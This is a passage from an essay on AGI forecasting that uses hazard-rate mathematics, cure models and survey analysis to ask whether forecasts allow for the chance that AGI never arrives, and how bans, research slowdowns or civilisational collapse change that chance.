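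Others reply that the slowdown needn't begin before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, estimated that data centres spread across the United States could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts for a single training run, and that chip makers could produce enough chips for a run of similar size. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the computing power of those at the time of writing, along with hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of electricity. It argues that this is feasible if AI revenue keeps tripling each year. A thousandfold increase is another 694 trials. If these trials raised an eventual limit on the total, they would reduce the chance that the event never occurs, but they can't show whether there is such a limit.

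A temporary dip in research matters least. If a recession stops all AI research for five years and the research then resumes as before, every forecast date moves five years later, but the chance that the event never occurs stays the same.

### When would a ban make never possible?

A permanent ban that everyone obeyed would limit the number of trials. If governments imposed it after total research had doubled once more, the chance that the event never occurs would be 85 percent, given a starting chance of 1/400. If they imposed it today, the chance would be 100 percent. But people can evade bans, and governments can lift them.

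If 1 percent of today's researchers carry on in secret and their number stays constant, total research takes 960 years to double but still grows without limit. AGI then has even odds of arriving within about 50,000 years and is certain to arrive eventually. A ban that fails to stop all research leaves a chance that AGI never arrives only if the secret research shrinks fast enough for its total to stay finite.

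The criterion also applies to the lifting of a ban. If a ban has a constant 2 percent chance of being lifted each year, it has even odds of lasting 34 years and is certain to end eventually. Research then resumes, and the ban has only delayed AGI. If the chance starts at 2 percent but falls by a twentieth each year, because people get used to life without AGI research, the yearly chances total 40 percent, and the ban has a 67 percent chance of lasting forever. If nobody breaks the ban, there is then also a 67 percent chance that AGI is never developed.

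A temporary ban may cause a delay shorter than the ban itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the pace of progress. If research stopped for five years while chip production continued, it could restart at 32 times its old pace.

### If civilisation ends first

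AGI may also fail to arrive because civilisation collapses for good before anyone builds it. Suppose that AGI has a constant hazard rate h for as long as civilisation lasts, and that civilisation has a constant hazard rate r of ending. One of the two events will certainly happen first, and each has a share of the chances in proportion to its rate, so

chance of never = r/(h + r).

With h at 2 percent a year and r at 0.1 percent, this is 0.1/2.1, or 4.8 percent.

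The criterion applies to the chance that AGI arrives now given only that it hasn't arrived yet. That condition includes worlds in which nobody is left to build it, so a constant 2 percent a year, which assumes that civilisation still exists, is the wrong hazard rate. Using it makes AGI seem certain, because its total over all time is infinite. The correct hazard rate is h multiplied by the probability that civilisation still exists, given that AGI hasn't arrived. It starts at 2 percent a year and falls to 1.5 percent after 100 years, 0.5 percent after 200 and 0.07 percent after 300. Its total over all time is ln 21, or 3.04, which gives the correct chance that AGI never arrives, exp(−3.04), or 4.8 percent.

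A forecaster would never see this decline, because she makes each forecast knowing that civilisation still exists. If the rates are constant and known, her yearly probability of AGI stays at 2 percent and her probability that it never arrives stays at 4.8 percent, however long she waits. Forecasters therefore can't determine whether AGI is certain by summing yearly probabilities that assume civilisation survives.

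Even if civilisation becomes perfectly safe after a hundred years, the chance that AGI never arrives is still 4.2 percent, because most of the danger comes in the early years, when AGI is least likely to have arrived.

Even if AGI would be certain to arrive as long as civilisation lasted, a slowdown can therefore raise the chance that it never does, because civilisation has more time to end first. If the yearly chance of AGI falls from 2 to 0.5 percent while the yearly risk of civilisation ending stays at 0.1 percent, the chance that AGI never arrives rises from 4.8 to 17 percent. With the same risk in the research model with a starting chance of 1/400, that chance is 11 percent if research keeps growing by 11 percent a year and about 50 percent if the workforce stays constant.

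## Can a forecast for the coming decades show whether it allows for never?

Most forecasts of AGI stop at 2100 or sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a yearly probability, always below one, for every year up to some last year N and says nothing about later years. Her figures determine S(N), the chance that the event hasn't happened by then. It follows from the criterion that

chance of never = S(N) × exp(−remaining hazard),

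where the remaining hazard is the cumulative hazard after year N. If she continues her list with 1 percent every year, the remaining hazard is infinite and the event is certain. If she continues it with zeros, the chance of never is S(N) itself. For any value π in between, she needs a remaining hazard of ln(S(N)/π). None of these continuations changes a single number that she has already stated.

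A smooth decline over the stated years doesn't show whether a forecast allows for never, either. The harmonic and geometric forecasters both began at 10 percent, and their smooth curves nearly matched for a decade, but only the geometric forecast allows for never. The stated years give only an upper limit on the chance of never, which is S(N), the chance that the event hasn't happened by the end of those years.

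### The 20 percent left over in 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) both put an 80 percent chance on AGI before 2100. The other 20 percent covers both AGI arriving after 2100 and AGI never arriving.

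Suppose the yearly probability of AGI in 2100 is 0.5 percent, with time counted from 1956 so that 2100 is year 144. If the hazard rate then falls as 1/t, it equals 0.72/t. Its total is infinite, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually. If the rate falls as 1/t², the total hazard after 2100 is 0.005 × 144, or 0.72. The chance of never is then 0.2 × exp(−0.72), or 9.7 percent, about half of the 20 percent chance that AGI has not arrived by 2100.

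| Hazard rate after 2100, starting at 0.5% a year | No AGI by 2200 | No AGI by 3100 | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t | 13.7% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t² | 14.9% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Halves every 20 years | 17.4% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

All four rows are consistent with everything the panel said about this century. The 9.7 percent also depends on the date from which time is counted and, more strongly, on the assumed hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year in 2100. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the figure to 12.1 percent, because a power law falls faster when less time has passed since its start. Given that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put the chance of arrival at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. If one person held all these median views, her unconditional chances would be 20 percent by 2039, 40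 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. Her hazard rate would average about 2 percent a year from 2065 to 2100, so a rate of 0.5 percent in 2100 requires a steep fall late in the century. If the rate were still 2 percent in 2100 and then fell as 1/t², the chance of never would be 1.1 percent.

The wording of the question further complicates the 20 percent figure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article instead describes the standard as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical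 work tasks. That standard is harder in one respect, because the system must beat the best humans rather than the 90th-percentile professional, and so it is more likely never to be met.

The 20 percent therefore includes worlds where AGI comes after 2100, never comes, or exists but nobody sells it or most panelists deny that it qualifies. Suppose a panelist thinks that a majority would recognise AGI 95 percent of the time if it existed, and would wrongly announce it 5 percent of the time if it didn't. Her answer of 80 percent then implies an 83 percent chance that AGI exists before 2100, which leaves 17 percent, not 20, for its arriving later or never.

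### One history and no population

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate how many patients a treatment has cured, but they have the great advantage of observing many patients. Their standard tool is the mixture cure model, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces to Boag (1949) and to Berkson and Gage (1952). If researchers follow the patients until nearly everyone who will ever relapse has done so, they can read the cured fraction from the level where the survival curve flattens.

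With shorter follow-up, the data can't show how many patients are cured. Suppose that 40 percent of patients are free of relapse after five years. All of them may be cured, half of them may be cured while the rest relapse later, or all of them may relapse later. *Single-index mixture cure model under monotonicity constraints* (2022) makes the general point that data which end too early can't separate a cured patient from one who will relapse after the study closes. A forecaster of AGI has the same difficulty, with only one case to observe.

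Even a precise formula may not settle the question in practice. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which a model can be identifiable. In the first, the mathematical form alone ensures that different parameter values give different curves. In the second, researchers can recover those values from the data they have, which for cure models requires sufficient follow-up. Hazard rates that fall as 1/t^0.9 and 1/t^1.1 are identifiable in the first sense, since one has an infinite total and the other a finite one, but it would take an extremely long time to tell them apart by observation.

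Suppose both hazard rates are 0.3 percent a year in 2026, year 70 of AI research, and a forecaster gives each exponent a 50 percent chance of being correct.

| Further years without AGI | Chance of this if p = 0.9 | Chance of this if p = 1.1 | Her credence in p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 50.4% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| 10,000 | 25.9% | 43.9% | 62.9% |
| 1 million | 3.5% | 27.4% | 88.8% |
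| Forever | 0 | 12.2% | 100% |

The two curves put the chance of a century without AGI at 82.3 and 83.7 percent, so such a century would raise her confidence in the second curve only from 50 to 50.4 percent. To tell the curves apart within a century, she would need to watch about 3,000 copies of the world, enough to make the gap roughly twice the sampling error. Even then she would only have chosen between two formulas, and a third could match the better one for that century and differ from it afterwards.

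Rodríguez notes that if an event hasn't occurred, researchers may be unable to tell from the data whether it ever will, and can then estimate only the unconditional hazard. For AGI, they can't estimate even that without a prior, because seventy years without AGI are about as likely under a rate of one in a million a year as under a rate of zero.

Two forecasters who give identical probabilities up to 2100 will have identical scores by then, whatever happens, even if one is certain that AGI will eventually arrive and the other gives a 9.7 percent chance that it never will. A good record on this century's questions is therefore no evidence of good judgement about what happens afterwards. Evidence about that later period has to come from elsewhere, such as physical limits on computing or the conditions under which people would stop research for good.

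### How current forecasts record never

Answers to the panel's question at least show how much probability is left over. It is much harder to tell whether respondents allowed for never in the large survey that Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues ran in October 2023. They asked AI researchers when machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of three periods, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of never cannot accurately answer the 90 percent question, because her probability cannot rise above 80 percent.

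Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the median survey answer for a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. For a 90 percent chance, the median was 100 years and the mean about a million. A few extreme answers must account for these means, and some may have been attempts to write "never" in a box that accepted only numbers.

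The survey's analysts then fitted a gamma distribution of waiting times to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Every gamma distribution gives finite waiting times a total probability of one, and its hazard rate levels off at a positive constant, so the fitted curves make eventual automation certain regardless of what respondents believed. A researcher who gives 10 percent within fifty years because she thinks full automation is probably impossible is treated the same as one who expects it in two or three centuries. Adamczewski points out that the respondents never saw the curves, and that turning three points into a full distribution always adds assumptions. He replaces the gamma with more flexible curves that pass exactly through the answers. These fit the stated points better but provide no evidence about the centuries after them.

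The far end of such a curve is not very reliable. The original method gives an 80 percent chance by 2110 if the question is about tasks and by 2843 if it is about occupations, but neither date shows whether AGI might never arrive. The questions are also about what machines could do, so they leave out the possibility that people could build such machines but choose not to. The headline estimate from Grace and colleagues, a 50 percent chance by 2047 for all tasks, assumes that science continues without disruption, which excludes another way AGI might not arrive.

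Forecasting platforms usually group "never" and "very late" into a single outcome. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) stays open until December 2199. In August 2025, its community forecast had a median of July 2032 and a 1.4 percent probability for dates after 2199. A month earlier, the forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets a lower standard, had a 1.5 percent probability for dates after 2200.

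According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, forecasters can put probability beyond the last date of a date question if its upper bound is open, and the question can resolve there. If the bound is closed, they can't record any chance that the event never happens. One question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than 29 March 2022. The booster flew in April 2023, but the question would have resolved the same way if SpaceX had cancelled the booster.

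The community forecast therefore puts the chance of never at 1.4 percent at most, though individual forecasters may put it much higher. This doesn't contradict the panel's 20 percent, because the two questions are about different events. The Metaculus question is about a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, while the panel's is about outperforming strong professionals in every non-physical occupation.

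Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question to a prediction market and displays one expected year, about 2036. Any chance that AGI never arrives would make the mean wait infinite or undefined, so a finite figure must either leave out that possibility or assign it a finite date. A reader therefore can't infer from the expected year that the traders consider AGI certain.

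A model that extrapolates a trend can rule out "never" even if its author didn't intend it to. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures group, estimates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its basic method, the speed-up minus one keeps doubling at an estimated pace until it reaches the level that corresponds to automated coding. Any quantity that keeps doubling at a fixed pace eventually passes every finite threshold. Uncertainty about the pace and the threshold spreads out the arrival dates, but the model allows for "never" only if its author also gives some probability to the trend stopping before the threshold. Leaving out that possibility may be a reasonable simplification in a forecast of the next few years, as long as nobody takes the resulting curve to mean that the event is inevitable.

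### Does it matter whether the event is late or never?

For any decision whose consequences end by 2100, it makes no difference whether an event will never occur or will occur in ten thousand years. The value of such a decision depends only on the probabilities up to 2100, so forecasts that agree on those probabilities lead to the same choice.

The argument also applies to later dates if future money is discounted. Without discounting, a promise to pay $1 million whenever AGI arrives is worth the full million under the 1/t forecast from the first table and about $903,000 under the 1/t² forecast, a difference of $97,000. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, the difference shrinks to about $1,200, which pension funds and governments can ignore.

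People who add up long-run costs or benefits without discounting can't ignore the difference between the two forecasts. Over the million years after 2100, the expected number of years without AGI is about 1,100 under the 1/t forecast and about 97,000 under the 1/t² forecast. If a precaution costs the same amount every year until AGI arrives, its expected total cost after 2100 is nearly ninety times higher under the 1/t² forecast, even though both forecasts give the same 20 percent chance that AGI has not arrived by 2100. Extending the period widens the gap, but over unlimited time both expected values are infinite, so comparing them is useless.

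Whether a forecast allows for never can affect even dates within this century if its median is conditional on the event happening. A Forecasting Research Institute section heading gives a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but 2050 is the median only if the panel recognises AGI before 2100. Linear interpolation between the panel's figures gives an unconditional median of about 2057. The median conditional on AGI ever happening is 2057 in the 1/t forecast, which makes AGI certain, and 2054 in the 1/t² forecast, which doesn't.

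The practical person is right about the mathematical limit, but is also wrong to treat never as just an extreme form of late. The outcomes recorded under "never" are not all equally remote. If AGI is impossible, little that people do now will change that. But AGI might also never arrive because civilisation ends in the next century, which is a disaster that people might prevent and calls for very different action from a ten-thousand-year wait.

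### Questions that make the tail explicit

A survey could draw out most of this information with a few more questions.

1. What exactly counts as the event, and who decides that it has happened?
2. What are the chances that it happens by 2100, that it happens later, and that it never happens? The three figures should total 100 percent.
3. If it hasn't happened by 2100, what probability would you give it for the next year? What would you say after another hundred years without it, and after another thousand?
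4. Do your figures assume that research continues and civilisation survives? If so, how likely is it that one of them ends before the event happens?
5. Is your median for all possible futures, for those where the event happens by 2100, or for those where it happens at any time?
6. If you give some probability to never, how much of it is for the event being impossible, and how much for people not bringing it about?

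Few people have firm opinions about the year 3100, and a forecaster could reasonably answer with ranges. But her answers to questions 2 and 3 constrain each other, so she can check whether they are consistent. Suppose she gives a 20 percent chance that the event hasn't happened by 2100, including 5 percent that it never does. Her total hazard after 2100 must then be ln(20/5), or 1.39. If her yearly probability is 0.5 percent in 2100 and falls as a power of the time since 1956, the exponent must be about 1.52, which puts the yearly probability at about 0.22 percent in 2200. If she instead says 0.3 percent, as a 1/t decline would give, she must either lower her figure for never or explain why the decline would speed up after 2200.
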